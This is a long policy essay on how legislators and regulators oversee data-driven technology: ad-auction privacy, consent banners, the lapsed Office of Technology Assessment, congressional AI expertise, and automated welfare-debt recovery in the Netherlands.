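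Companies that lose an ad auction still receive the user's data. Few technical controls stop them from keeping it, and the EFF, an American digital-rights group, points out that anyone posing as an advertiser can collect it. *The Biggest Data Breach* (2022), a report by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, estimated that the auctions exposed the average American's online activity and location 747 times a day, and the average European's 376 times. Those counts come from a confidential industry source, so outsiders cannot check them. Google itself, however, listed 4,698 companies that could receive such data about Americans and 1,058 that could receive it about Europeans.

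### Why the harm is hard to trace

The data broker Mobilewalla collected more than 500 million advertising identifiers paired with precise locations between January 2018 and June 2020, according to an FTC complaint (2024). It kept data even from auctions it had lost. The EFF reports that Mobilewalla's customers used the information to track union organizers and to find the home addresses of health workers whom rival employers wanted to recruit.

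Fire-alarm oversight needs someone who can identify a grievance and its source, but people whose data is sold through online advertising often can do neither. A nurse who gets a recruiting letter from another hospital may not regard it as a harm. If the nurse wonders how the hospital got the address, the trail leads back through the hospital's supplier, a data broker and an exchange to an app that may have nothing to do with nursing. None of those companies has to tell the nurse about the others. A refused borrower, by contrast, learns the name of the agency that supplied the credit report.

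Companies in the market often understand it only partly themselves. The ICO found in 2019 that many did not fully understand the privacy issues. The European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026) concluded that advertisers and publishers still lacked the information to decide where to spend their money, even if they wanted to avoid funding fraud or illegal content.

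### Notice and choice in Washington

The FTC relied on self-regulation when the commercial web was a few years old. It surveyed about 1,400 websites for *Privacy Online* (1998) and found that more than 85 percent collected personal information, but only 14 percent of the commercial sites in its random sample gave any notice of what they did with it. The next year it told Congress that a law was not yet necessary, because self-regulation was the least intrusive and most efficient way to protect people's privacy.

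By May 2000 the FTC had changed its mind. Most sites now posted some notice, but only a fifth of a random sample had even partly adopted all four practices the agency wanted: notice, choice, access to one's own data, and security. The commissioners voted 3 to 2 to ask Congress for a law. In 2001 a new chairman, Timothy Muris, set that request aside and focused on enforcing existing law.

Existing law banned unfair and deceptive practices. Deception was easier to prove, since the FTC could compare a company's conduct with its privacy policy. Companies therefore faced less legal risk if they reserved broad rights in a long, vague policy than if they made strong promises and broke them. The Mobilewalla case, which relied on unfairness, was the first in which the FTC alleged that retaining data collected from ad auctions could be unlawful, according to MediaPost's *FTC Restricts Mobilewalla From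 Collecting RTB Location Data*. The company settled without admitting wrongdoing.

The biggest test of notice and choice in Congress came in April 2018, after newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, held Facebook data that a researcher had gathered through a personality quiz. About 300,000 people had installed the quiz, but Facebook had also let it collect data about their friends, so up to 87 million people were affected. Almost none of them had seen the quiz or agreed to it.

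Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified for two days before committees of the Senate and House. Some of the questions drew ridicule for how little the legislators seemed to know. In his answers, Zuckerberg repeatedly pointed to the control that users had over what they shared. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) cites research by Ari Waldman on more than fifteen hearings before the Senate Commerce Committee between 2015 and 2020, in which technology executives presented privacy as a matter of individual control every time. This position is convenient for a company because a person who has settings to adjust also appears responsible for the result.

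Congress passed no general privacy law in response. The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in July 2019, a record for a privacy case, but largely because the company had broken an earlier settlement with the agency.

### A ballot initiative in California

Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, succeeded in California where the hearings in Washington had not. He spent about $3 million on an initiative that would let people find out what data companies sold about them and make the companies stop selling it. He told Gizmodo he wanted to be able to ask Amazon which companies had bought his data. The campaign collected 625,000 signatures, almost twice the number it needed, according to IVN's *California Legislature Passes Most Sweeping Privacy Protection in Country* (2018).

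California lets sponsors withdraw an initiative until shortly before it goes on the ballot. In 2018 the deadline was June 28. Mactaggart and the legislature's negotiators reached a tentative deal on June 21, according to Metaverse Law's *California Privacy Update* (2018). Lawmakers received the amended bill one day before the deadline. The two chambers then passed it 69 to 0 and 36 to 0, Capitol Weekly reported, and the governor signed it that afternoon.

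Outrage over Cambridge Analytica helped, and Facebook stopped funding the campaign against the initiative during the week of Zuckerberg's testimony. But outrage can't be the whole explanation, because Congress had heard about the same scandal and done nothing. Unlike anyone in Washington, Mactaggart could put a law into force without the legislature's consent. California's legislators also find it much harder to amend a law that voters have passed than one of their own, as The Register's *Google weeps as its home state of California passes its own GDPR* (2018) explained. Technology companies therefore had to choose between a bill they could try to soften later and a campaign that might cost them $100 million and still leave them with a law that was hard to change.

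They chose the bill, which was already weaker than the initiative. The initiative would have let people sue over any violation, while the act limited private suits to certain data breaches and left the state's attorney general to enforce the rest. Legislators had agreed on a first round of amendments within about two months, according to IAPP, the privacy profession's trade association. Mactaggart went back to the voters in November 2020 with Proposition 24, which 56 percent supported. It created a separate privacy agency and barred the legislature from passing amendments that would weaken the law's purpose.

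The episode is a good example of information shortcuts. Few of the people who signed are likely to have studied the auction system, but they could understand a demand to know who was selling their data. The episode is less encouraging about access, because the campaign needed a sponsor who could spend $3 million. The act also kept most of notice and choice, since companies could keep selling an adult's data until that person told them to stop.

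### What people understand when they agree

Notice and choice requires people to read the notices. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor calculated how long this would take in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008). The median policy among the 75 most popular websites was 2,514 words long. At 250 words a minute, it takes ten minutes to read. They estimated that an American internet user visited 1,462 different websites a year, so

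1,462 sites × 10 minutes ≈ 14,620 minutes ≈ 244 hours a year,

or 40 minutes a day. Even skimming would take about 154 hours. If every American internet user read the policies in full, the time would be worth $781 billion a year, compared with about $21 billion that companies then spent on online advertising in the United States.

The estimate understates the reading required, because it covers only the sites that people knowingly visit. In 2019, the ICO counted over 450 listed vendors in the main European consent system. If each had a policy of median length, a person would need 75 hours to read all the policies before clicking "accept" once.

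People could get by without reading privacy policies if they knew roughly what companies do. Joseph Turow and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School have tested whether people know this since the early 2000s. In their 2003 survey, 57 percent of adults who used the internet at home believed that a site with a privacy policy would not share their information with other companies. The words "privacy policy" thus falsely reassured people about the practices that the policy disclosed.

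Twenty years later, *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (2023) reported how 2,014 adults answered 17 true-or-false questions about data practices and the law. Seventy-seven percent got nine or fewer right, close to what guessing would produce, and only one person earned the equivalent of an A. More than eight in ten did not know that the federal health privacy law leaves apps free to sell much of the health data they collect. About four in five thought Congress should act urgently, but saying so in a survey takes little effort, and few members of Congress have reason to fear losing their seats over data brokers.

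European law seems to require more. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Two studies examined what happened when websites implemented that standard with pop-ups.

For *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Christine Utz and colleagues ran three field experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German shopping website, varying the consent notice's position, choices and wording. Notices at the lower left of the screen drew the most responses, and pre-ticked boxes and highlighted buttons raised acceptance considerably. When visitors had to select each use of their data themselves, fewer than one in a thousand agreed to everything. That figure probably understates people's willingness, since ticking several boxes is a nuisance and many visitors ignored the notice. Pre-ticked boxes overstate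 it, because unticking them is also a nuisance.

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), by Midas Nouwens and colleagues, examined the consent pop-ups on 680 British websites that used the five most popular consent tools. Only 11.8 percent met three minimal conditions the researchers drew from the law: a person had to act to consent, rejecting had to be as easy as accepting, and no box could start out ticked. Half of the sites had no button to reject everything. The researchers then showed eight designs to 40 people as they browsed. Moving the reject button off the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting detailed choices on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The sample was small, but the German experiments found effects in the same direction with a far larger one.

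A company that designs its own consent notice can therefore choose, within limits, how many people will consent. This makes a high acceptance rate better evidence of how the notice was designed than of what the public thinks.

### Eighty months to settle a complaint

Many European consent pop-ups use the Transparency and Consent Framework, which the trade association IAB Europe introduced in April 2018. It encodes a person's choices as a string of characters and sends it to advertising companies, so that each knows what the person has accepted. Before the launch, the association's chief executive conceded in an email, quoted in Brave's *A summary of the ICO report on RTB*, that it was "technically impossible" for a user to know in advance about every company in an auction, and that this seemed incompatible with consent under the GDPR.

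In September 2018, Johnny Ryan, then at the browser company Brave, and the British campaigners Jim Killock and Michael Veale complained to regulators about real-time bidding. The ICO agreed with much of their complaint. Its 2019 report found that the framework's consent requests broke the law where bid requests included sensitive data such as health or religion. The ICO gave the industry time to adjust, and in May 2020 it paused the investigation, citing the pandemic.

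Related complaints against IAB Europe went to the Belgian Data Protection Authority, because the association has its office in Brussels. On February 2, 2022, the authority found that the framework violated the GDPR, partly because its explanations were too vague for users to understand what would happen to their data. It fined IAB Europe €250,000 and ordered it to draw up a plan to correct the violations. The association appealed, and a Belgian court sent questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

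In March 2024 the Court of Justice held that the string of characters counts as personal data when a company can link it to an identifier such as an IP address, and that IAB Europe shared responsibility for recording people's preferences, though not automatically for what advertising companies did with the data afterwards. On May 14, 2025, the Brussels court annulled the 2022 decision on procedural grounds but endorsed most of the authority's reasoning and upheld the fine, according to the Belgian DPA's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025). The court rejected the claim that IAB Europe was responsible for the auctions themselves.

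The two sides gave the public opposite accounts of this result. IAB UK's *The Belgian Market Court annuls APD's decision regarding TCF* (2025) presented it as a victory for the association. Debusseré and Roex, the complainants' lawyers, insisted that the court had upheld every infringement they had alleged. A reader who relied on either side's account would have learned little about the result itself.

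This judgment came 80 months after the first complaint and roughly 16 years after real-time bidding came into wide use, in about 2009. IAB Europe revised the framework in 2023 while the case continued, but the auctions never stopped. By the ICCL's figures, the fine was about 0.001% of what European advertisers had spent through such systems in 2019.

In a newer case, the Norwegian Consumer Council, with the privacy group noyb, complained in 2020 that the dating app Grindr was sharing users' data with advertising firms. On October 2, 2026, Norway's data protection authority fined one of those firms, the Microsoft subsidiary Xandr, which ran auctions, €8.6 million, as the European Data Protection Board's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* (2026) reports. Xandr had relied on the consent that Grindr collected, which was invalid. The authority ruled that a company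 must check for itself whether people have agreed. If regulators elsewhere follow this ruling, companies that receive data further along the chain will no longer be able to rely on a click on one app's pop-up. But the case took more than six years, and it began with a consumer body that had the staff to investigate what apps send and to whom.

### Fewer banners, on whose terms

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed making consent easier by letting people set their preferences once, in a browser or another program. Websites would have to follow those preferences, though news media would be exempt. Browsers had offered a similar "Do Not Track" setting more than 15 years earlier, but advertisers ignored it because nothing required them to comply (Dachwitz, 2026, *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*).

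The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, removed the binding signal from its draft in June 2026. Germany, France, Google and the tracking industry's lobby groups had opposed it. Publishers do have an argument, which is that browser companies would gain influence over everyone else's income. Still, this looks like quiet politics, because millions of people dislike cookie banners but hardly any follow a Council working text. Nineteen organizations have asked for the signal to be restored, according to *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (Rijo, 2026).

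EU governments agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026. It lists six purposes for which a site would not need consent, including counting visitors and measuring advertisements that depend only on the page's content. After a refusal, a site would have to wait four months before asking again (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The position would also let companies train AI systems on personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest". None of this is law, and negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament settles its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*).

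California, by contrast, already requires businesses to honor a browser's opt-out signal, and a law signed in October 2025 requires browsers to offer one starting in January 2027.

### The case for tracking, and Apple's prompt

The industry argues that advertising pays for services people value and use for free, and that their behavior shows they prefer this bargain, whatever they tell pollsters. There is real evidence for this. *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du, 2020) found that only 0.23 percent of American ad views came from people who had used the industry's opt-out program. Ads shown to them earned 52 percent less than comparable ads shown to other people. If everyone opted out, many publishers could lose a lot of money.

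How much publishers would lose without tracking is in dispute. In *Online Tracking and Publishers' Revenues* (2019), Veronica Marotta, Vibhanshu Abhishek and Alessandro Acquisti studied a large media company's sales and found that it earned only about 4 percent more when a visitor's cookie was available. The studies used different data and methods, and neither shows what prices would be if no advertiser could track anyone, since advertisers would still have to spend their budgets somewhere.

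A larger problem with the argument from behavior is that behavior depends on what people know and what they have to do to opt out. In a survey of 2,300 people for the ICO, 63 percent found it acceptable for advertising to fund free content. That fell to 36 percent after they read an explanation of the auction. Defaults matter as much as knowledge. The opt-out program required people to learn that it existed, find it and use it.

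Apple changed the default on April 26, 2021, when it began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking a person across other companies' apps and websites. An app that didn't get permission could not read the phone's advertising ID. The measurement firm Adjust found that 16 percent of users agreed in May 2021 and about 25 percent a year later. So most people refused when asked directly, though almost nobody had sought out the older program. Apple's wording was not neutral, since "track" sounds worse than "personalize". But the prompt was short, and people could answer it without knowing what a bid request is.

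The rule reached users ten months after Apple announced it in June 2020. In February 2022 Facebook's parent company, Meta, estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue that year. No privacy regulator had imposed a loss on that scale. Apple could move so fast because it controls which apps an iPhone owner can install and did not need to win a vote or an appeal.

The prompt did not end tracking. *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), by Konrad Kollnig and colleagues, compared 1,759 apps before and after Apple introduced the prompt and found about as many tracking tools in them as before. Some apps had begun to identify phones by other means. Apple also sells advertising itself, and in March 2025 France's competition authority fined it €150 million for the way it had imposed the prompt, while accepting the prompt's aim of protecting privacy. That October, Apple warned that pressure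 from other European competition authorities might force it to withdraw the feature in Europe, a decision in which the people who had refused tracking would have no say.

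## The US Congress after the Office of Technology Assessment

When members of Congress questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018, they could no longer turn to the Office of Technology Assessment, a small agency of scientists and policy analysts that had advised them until 1995. Congress founded the Office because it disliked depending on experts who had a stake in its decisions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees often took scientific advice from the same people who had conceived a program and would spend the money if it went ahead. Members who now learn about AI from the companies that sell it are in a similar position.

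The Technology Assessment Act passed in October 1972. Its supporters wanted early warning of the good and bad effects of new technologies, from a source that did not answer to the president.

### How the Office worked

The chair of a congressional committee could request a study, either independently or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The Office's director and its board could also start studies, but an ordinary member of Congress could not. The board had six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party, and its chair alternated between the two chambers.

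The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Assessment Process* describes what happened after a congressional committee asked for a study. Staff checked that the Office had the resources and that both parties were interested, and the board decided whether to go ahead. The Office then assembled a panel of experts and people with a stake in the issue, which met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticize drafts. Panel members did not have to agree, since the Office wanted a range of views and took responsibility for the conclusions. Staff and outside experts reviewed the finished draft, the director approved it and the board authorized its release. The committee got the full report, every member of Congress got a summary, and the public could read both. A full assessment took one to two years.

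By the end, the Office had a staff of about 200. Two-thirds were researchers, and more than half of those had doctorates. Nearly 5,000 outsiders a year took part in its panels and workshops. It produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. Its budget rose from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, around 1 percent of what Congress spent on itself.

Few members read the reports. Peter Blair, a former assistant director, recalls in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that people called the one-page versions "Senator-sized summaries". Committee staff did read the reports, and could then ask the people who wrote them further questions. When Congress was debating the Clean Air Act in the late 1980s, staff from both parties asked the Office's analysts how particular provisions would affect particular states. This is close to ideal for an intermediary,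 because the analysts knew the subject and each side could see that the other was getting the same answers.

The Office could not punish anyone, so it helped with only the first two parts of oversight, getting information and asking questions. Its board could issue subpoenas but never did. When a federal agency was slow to hand over data, Blair's team asked a board member who chaired a powerful committee to step in, and the team usually got what it needed.

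### Why Congress closed it

The Office made policy recommendations in its first assessment but, by Blair's account, not in any later one. Instead, it set out options and their likely consequences and left the choice to Congress. Its second director, Russell Peterson, tried to pick topics in advance from a list of priorities, but committee chairs objected because the work would take up staff they wanted for their own requests. John Gibbons, who took over in 1979, concentrated on serving the committees and kept the Office out of controversy where possible.

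The political scientist Bruce Bimber, in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, attributed this caution to the structure of Congress. Unlike a president's adviser, who serves one person and gains by pleasing him, the Office served members of both parties in both chambers, and a report that pleased one member could turn another against it. Neutrality therefore helped the Office survive, in addition to being a professional standard.

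The Office worked for a long time. In 1991 a joint project of two think tanks, one conservative and one centrist, found that members of both parties considered it highly credible. But Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019), drawing on Bimber, points out that by then it had few passionate defenders. No party had won a victory because of it, and Congress could pass a budget or a bill without it.

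The best-founded complaint about the Office of Technology Assessment was that it was slow. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said that its reports too often came out well after Congress had made its decision. Another complaint was that it duplicated the work of other agencies. Ron Packard, who led the House subcommittee on Congress's own budget, made this argument in 1995 while conceding that the Office had "done a good job". The Senate Appropriations Committee replied that the Congressional Research Service, one of the proposed substitutes, worked quite differently.

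The third complaint was partisanship, and it centered on missile defense. In 1984 the Office published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter that cast doubt on President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The conservative Heritage Foundation accused some of the Office's staff of trying to discredit the plan. Gibbons asked three analysts to review the paper, and they advised against withdrawing it, though Heritage considered the reviewers hostile to missile defense as well. The suspicion may have been understandable even if the paper was right. Most requests for studies came from committee chairs, and Democrats chaired every House committee from the Office's founding until 1995. Republicans had reason to see the choice of topics as Democratic, however fair the individual reports were.

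Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 on a promise to shrink government. Blair thinks missile defense mattered less to the Office's fate than the arrival of so many new members who had never used the Office and did not know what it was. Closing it also let the new majority say it had abolished an entire agency. A proposal to move a smaller version into the Congressional Research Service failed, and the Office shut at the end of September 1995. *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995), published in the New York Times that month, described the Office as "little known to the public". Because so few voters knew of it, no member risked losing votes over its closure.

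Congress never repealed the 1972 act that created the Office, so it could reopen the Office just by funding it. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left the money out.

### What filled the gap

*How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, uses records of 755,540 witnesses at congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018 to compare the two House committees that had relied most on the Office with the rest. After the Office closed, the share of witnesses from universities and think tanks at those two committees fell by at least 24 percent relative to the others. The committees had lost some of the expertise they needed to find good outside experts. However, Congress also cut committee staff that year, and the finding rests on only two committees, so the closure may not explain the whole drop.

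Two older agencies took over parts of the work. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions quickly, mainly from published material, so it helps less with technologies too new to have been written about much. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs, began doing technology assessments in 2002 and had completed 16 by early 2020. In 2019 it set up a science and technology team with 49 staff and plans for up to 140. The team now has more than 100, but Blair says it still lacks the outside experts and peer review that made the Office of Technology Assessment's reports strong.

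Meanwhile, committees had fewer people to read the material they received. Committee staff shrank by 38 percent between 1981 and 2015, according to a study Congress ordered, and members' own offices were spending more of their time answering constituents.

Companies have offered Congress their help. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google spent $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. The total of $48.5 million is slightly more than the Office's last budget in today's money, although Meta and Google also lobby on many subjects besides AI. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026), an article in favor of rebuilding the Office, reports that six large technology companies employ roughly 350 lobbyists, or two for every three members of Congress. Companies also brief congressional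 staff, some of whom have very little information. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says staff come to him knowing only that the boss "wants to do something on AI".

Outside fellowships supply some of the missing knowledge. The Horizon Fellowship places technology specialists in Congress and federal agencies, TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and Hammond's think tank trains conservative staff. Critics object that these programs too often have ties to the technology industry. Fellows with industry ties may still give honest advice, but members of Congress have little way to tell when that advice favors a sponsor or future employer. Banning such ties would exclude many of the people who understand the systems best. Kevin Kosar, a scholar of Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, thinks the fellowships do more good than harm,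 but asks why Congress borrows "brain power" from the technology sector when it could hire people itself.

Zach Graves, who has argued for reviving the Office, estimates that an equivalent would now cost about $100 million a year, a small sum by federal standards. In Kosar's view, the obstacle is that voters tend to think Congress already has too many staff.

Germany kept its parliamentary technology office, which published one of the first parliamentary studies of generative AI six months after ChatGPT came out. An office of this kind can evidently work faster than the American one usually did. The study's quick publication does not show whether it changed what German legislators did.

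### Whom senators hear

Leach analyzed six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Eight of the witnesses were technology executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Leach lists five others as having ties to the industry, two of them only in the past. The remaining eight were four academics, three people from media companies and their trade associations, and New Hampshire's secretary of state.

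The list is unusual compared with the long record that Ban and colleagues compiled. Federal officials make up a quarter of all congressional witnesses, and businesses and their trade associations about 17 percent. These six hearings had no federal officials, while technology executives alone made up 38 percent of witnesses. No one testified from a trade union or a consumer group, so the people most likely to raise a fire alarm about AI were missing. However, several witnesses with industry ties, such as the former OpenAI employee William Saunders, testified as critics, so counting affiliations exaggerates how much the witnesses agreed.

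Leach identified three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators repeated: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must lead because otherwise China will. Senators dropped some of the caution when they repeated these ideas. Altman told them he hoped AI would one day help cure cancer, but said current systems could not. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Blumenthal also said that a pause in AI development was not going to happen, though some experts had asked for one. An executive from the chip company Nvidia and Senator Cory Booker both said that the genie was out of the bottle.

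The examples are telling, but the method can't establish how common they were. Leach marked passages of one to six lines in the testimony and grouped them into themes, and no second reader checked the coding. The paper does not report how often each idea came up or was challenged. Leach also set out to find industry's influence on how senators understood AI, and a reader looking for skepticism might have chosen different quotations. A shared phrase also doesn't prove who persuaded whom. In September 2023, between the second and third hearings, Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of advanced AI to get a license, so a senator who thought AI was unstoppable was evidently still willing to regulate it.

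### Regulating without using

In September 2026 more than two dozen members of Congress and governors told Axios that they had never or rarely used AI (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026, *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*). Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, answered "Heavens no". Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House committee that controls spending, said she needed a "primer on AI". Axios did not survey all of Congress, so the interviews show that non-users hold important posts but not how many there are. Age is only part of the explanation. Senator John Hickenlooper, 74, said he used AI for everything, and Representative Don Beyer, 76, went back to school for a master's degree in machine learning.

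Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he didn't think he had ever used AI. He later added through a spokesperson that nobody needs to take heroin to know it should be regulated. Critics in the same article say that politicians who don't use AI cannot understand how fast it is changing.

Pallone is right that members of Congress do not need to use AI to be qualified to regulate it. Congress regulates aircraft and surgery without expecting its members to fly planes or perform operations. An hour with a chatbot would teach a member almost nothing about how a lender scores applicants or how well a company guards its most powerful model. It might even mislead the member, who would see the product only as its maker chose to present it.

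The comparison with heroin is weaker as a guide to what to do next. Heroin's effects don't change from year to year, and doctors and coroners with no stake in selling it have documented them thoroughly. AI systems change within months, and the companies that build them hold much of the evidence. Knowing that AI needs rules also does little to help a member decide which uses to restrict or what companies should have to report. A member who has never tried the technology can still make those decisions well, but only with advice from someone who understands it and has no reason to distort the truth. DeLauro's request for a primer is therefore a better answer than Pallone's, provided that someone independent writes the primer.

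Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is recruiting a fellow for the next Congress who will work only on AI. According to *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026), this appears to be the first time a House member has directly recruited personal staff for AI alone. In other House members' offices, staff who cover AI also cover other subjects, and most technical knowledge comes from committee staff, most of whom are hired by the party in power. Moran does not sit on the committees that handle the main AI bills, so he gets less of that help than some colleagues. Even so, in June 2026, before advertising the job, he introduced a bill that would make frontier developers report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. A legislator can see the need for such reporting without a specialist, but a specialist becomes more useful when someone has to define a "dangerous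 capability" in terms that a company cannot easily evade.

### Does expertise change votes?

According to Patashnik (2019), in *Can Congress Do Policy Analysis*, studies of Congress have mostly found that policy analysts' reports have little independent effect on legislators' decisions. He nonetheless thinks critics hold Congress to unrealistic standards. Weiss (1989), in *Congressional committees as users of analysis*, interviewed committee staff, who said they used analysis mainly as ammunition. They also took it seriously as a warning of trouble and as guidance on particular points, especially when they knew the source and understood its politics. It seldom led them to think about a problem in a new way.

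The Office itself did somewhat better than that general picture suggests. In *Congress and Policy Analysis*, Whiteman (1997) followed 92 congressional offices as they looked for information on four issues in the mid-1980s. In 318 interviews, he found that they knew of and used more analysis than earlier research had suggested, and that the Office's work was prominent on the issues it had studied. However, people can use a report without changing their minds because of it.

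Experiments come closer to measuring persuasion. Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, worked as an unpaid intern in a Southern state legislature and briefed about 75 legislators, each on four real bills that he drew at random from a set of 16. Each legislator got about a page of research and 15 minutes of discussion. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), he says that for every 20 legislators he briefed, one more agreed to cosponsor a bill. When he repeated the experiment the next year, the effect spread to officemates of the legislators he had briefed, at about 60 percent of its original strength.

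Christian Fong found something similar in Congress by studying members who joined a committee mid-session, when little else was changing. After a member joined, colleagues who had often cosponsored that member's bills voted with the member about four more times per session on the committee's subjects. They already agreed 73 percent of the time, so there was limited room for more agreement.

Legislators use information shortcuts just as voters do, and they often take their cue from a colleague who knows the subject. This affects how to interpret the Axios interviews. It matters little if most members of Congress never use a chatbot, as long as they can follow someone like Beyer, but it matters more if they follow the senior member of a key committee and that member is poorly informed. The bills Zelizer studied mostly concerned veterans, however, and he expects weaker effects on contested subjects.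 Expert advice is more likely to change a vote on the definition of a reportable incident than on whether federal law should override the states.

Stories can also get a legislator's attention. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment in late 2021 in which the researchers emailed about 7,300 state legislators an invitation to a webinar on AI. Some emails contained expert information. Others told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. The stories raised engagement by 30 percent compared with an email that only described the organization behind the webinar. Expert information did no better than the stories. The researchers measured engagement by clicks, registrations and attendance, and did not measure any effect on how legislators vote.

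Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions responded more, so expertise seems to help most where legislators already have staff to use it. This makes it harder to help the other legislatures. None of these studies measured whether briefed legislators ask better questions. The Clean Air Act work is the best evidence that they can, though it comes from a man who helped run the Office.

### Letting AI read the files

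If Congress will not pay for many more experts, software might do some of the reading those experts would have done. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, starts from a problem that predates AI. Agencies need expertise to govern complicated technologies, but the more expert they become, the harder it is for Congress, courts and the public to follow what they do. For example, a recent change to a single number, the federal limit on fine particles in the air, took three years, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page explanation.

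Caputo proposes that overseers use AI to question records like these, translating technical passages and finding the assumptions a decision depends on. A committee aide could ask which of the agency's health estimates most affected the new limit, then check the pages the software cited. Police-patrol oversight, which has always taken too much staff time to be popular, would take less. Congress also needs its own readers more than it did a few years ago. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended Congress's long-standing power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president, so members have less reason to treat those agencies as independent advisers.

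The same tools could in principle read an AI company's safety reports and test results. But Caputo's proposal concerns government agencies, which must keep a record of their reasons when they make rules. A private company has no such general duty. If it has not handed over its records, Congress would have to require or subpoena them before the tools could read them.

Congress would also have to decide whose AI to trust. If a committee used a developer's model to examine that developer's safety claims, the company would supply both the evidence and the tool for assessing it. The model might miss a weakness, even if nobody intended it to, and the aide using it might not know enough to notice. If the model ran on the company's servers, the committee's questions could also reveal where an investigation was heading. Comparing models from rival companies would catch some errors, but not those the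 models share. The GAO could keep the questions private by running a model on its own computers, but it would still need people who could read a sample of the original documents without AI and judge whether the model had missed anything important.

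## Automated welfare debts in the Netherlands and Australia

Welfare agencies in the Netherlands and Australia used software to look for people who might owe money, and demanded large sums from people who owed little or nothing. In each country, a legal adviser inside government warned in writing that the agency was breaking the law, but legislators did not see the warning for years, while the demands continued.

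Fire-alarm oversight should have worked fairly well in these cases. Unlike people whose data passes through an advertising auction, the victims knew they had lost money and which office had taken it, and many complained early.

### How Dutch parents came to owe a whole year's benefit

Since 2005 the Dutch government has paid part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96 percent for those on low incomes, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The tax authority pays in advance and works out the correct amount later, so if it decides parents were not entitled to the money, the poorest have the most to repay. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills and is also the highest administrative court, recommended a clause allowing exceptions in cases of hardship. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry by the House of Representatives,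 recounts that the cabinet refused, arguing that an office with so many payments to make had to run like a machine.

In 2009 the Dutch tax authority asked the state's lawyer what to do about parents who had not paid their share of the childcare bill. He favored judging each case individually and reducing the benefit, but thought one could argue that these parents were entitled to nothing. The authority chose the harsher reading, extended it to clerical errors such as a missing signature, and won in court.

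Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year and the state covers 90 percent. The parent receives €10,800 and should add €1,200, but adds only €1,000. Ninety percent of the €11,800 the childminder received is €10,620, so a proportional recalculation would leave the parent owing the state €180. Under the tax authority's "all or nothing" approach, the parent owed the full €10,800, although the money had already gone to the childminder.

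People could normally repay according to their means, but not if the tax authority blamed the debt on malice or gross negligence. The parent in the example would then have had to repay €450 a month for two years. The tax authority applied that label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. The government later checked a random sample and found the label unjustified by current standards in 94 percent of cases.

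### A model that scored nationality

In 2013 the Dutch media reported that a Bulgarian gang had collected benefits using fake addresses, and politicians demanded a crackdown. The tax authority adopted a "risk-classification model" that year. The model, trained on past examples of correct and incorrect applications, used several dozen indicators to score new applications by how likely they were to contain errors. If an application scored high, the tax authority suspended payment and an official checked the application by hand, without being able to see what had produced the score.

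One indicator was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without Dutch nationality got higher scores. Amnesty calls this racial profiling. If inspectors had checked foreign parents more closely in the past, they would have found more errors among them, and a model trained on those results would have learned to select more foreign parents for inspection.

Besides using the model, the tax authority stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected their childcare provider. In 2014 it cut off 232 families who used the same childminding agency, in a case known as CAF 11, and demanded up to three years of benefits back. Investigators had found no evidence of fraud at the agency. The tax authority also had a financial reason to be strict. It received €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup that sum every year by cutting incorrect payments, and wrongful recoveries counted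 equally towards this target.

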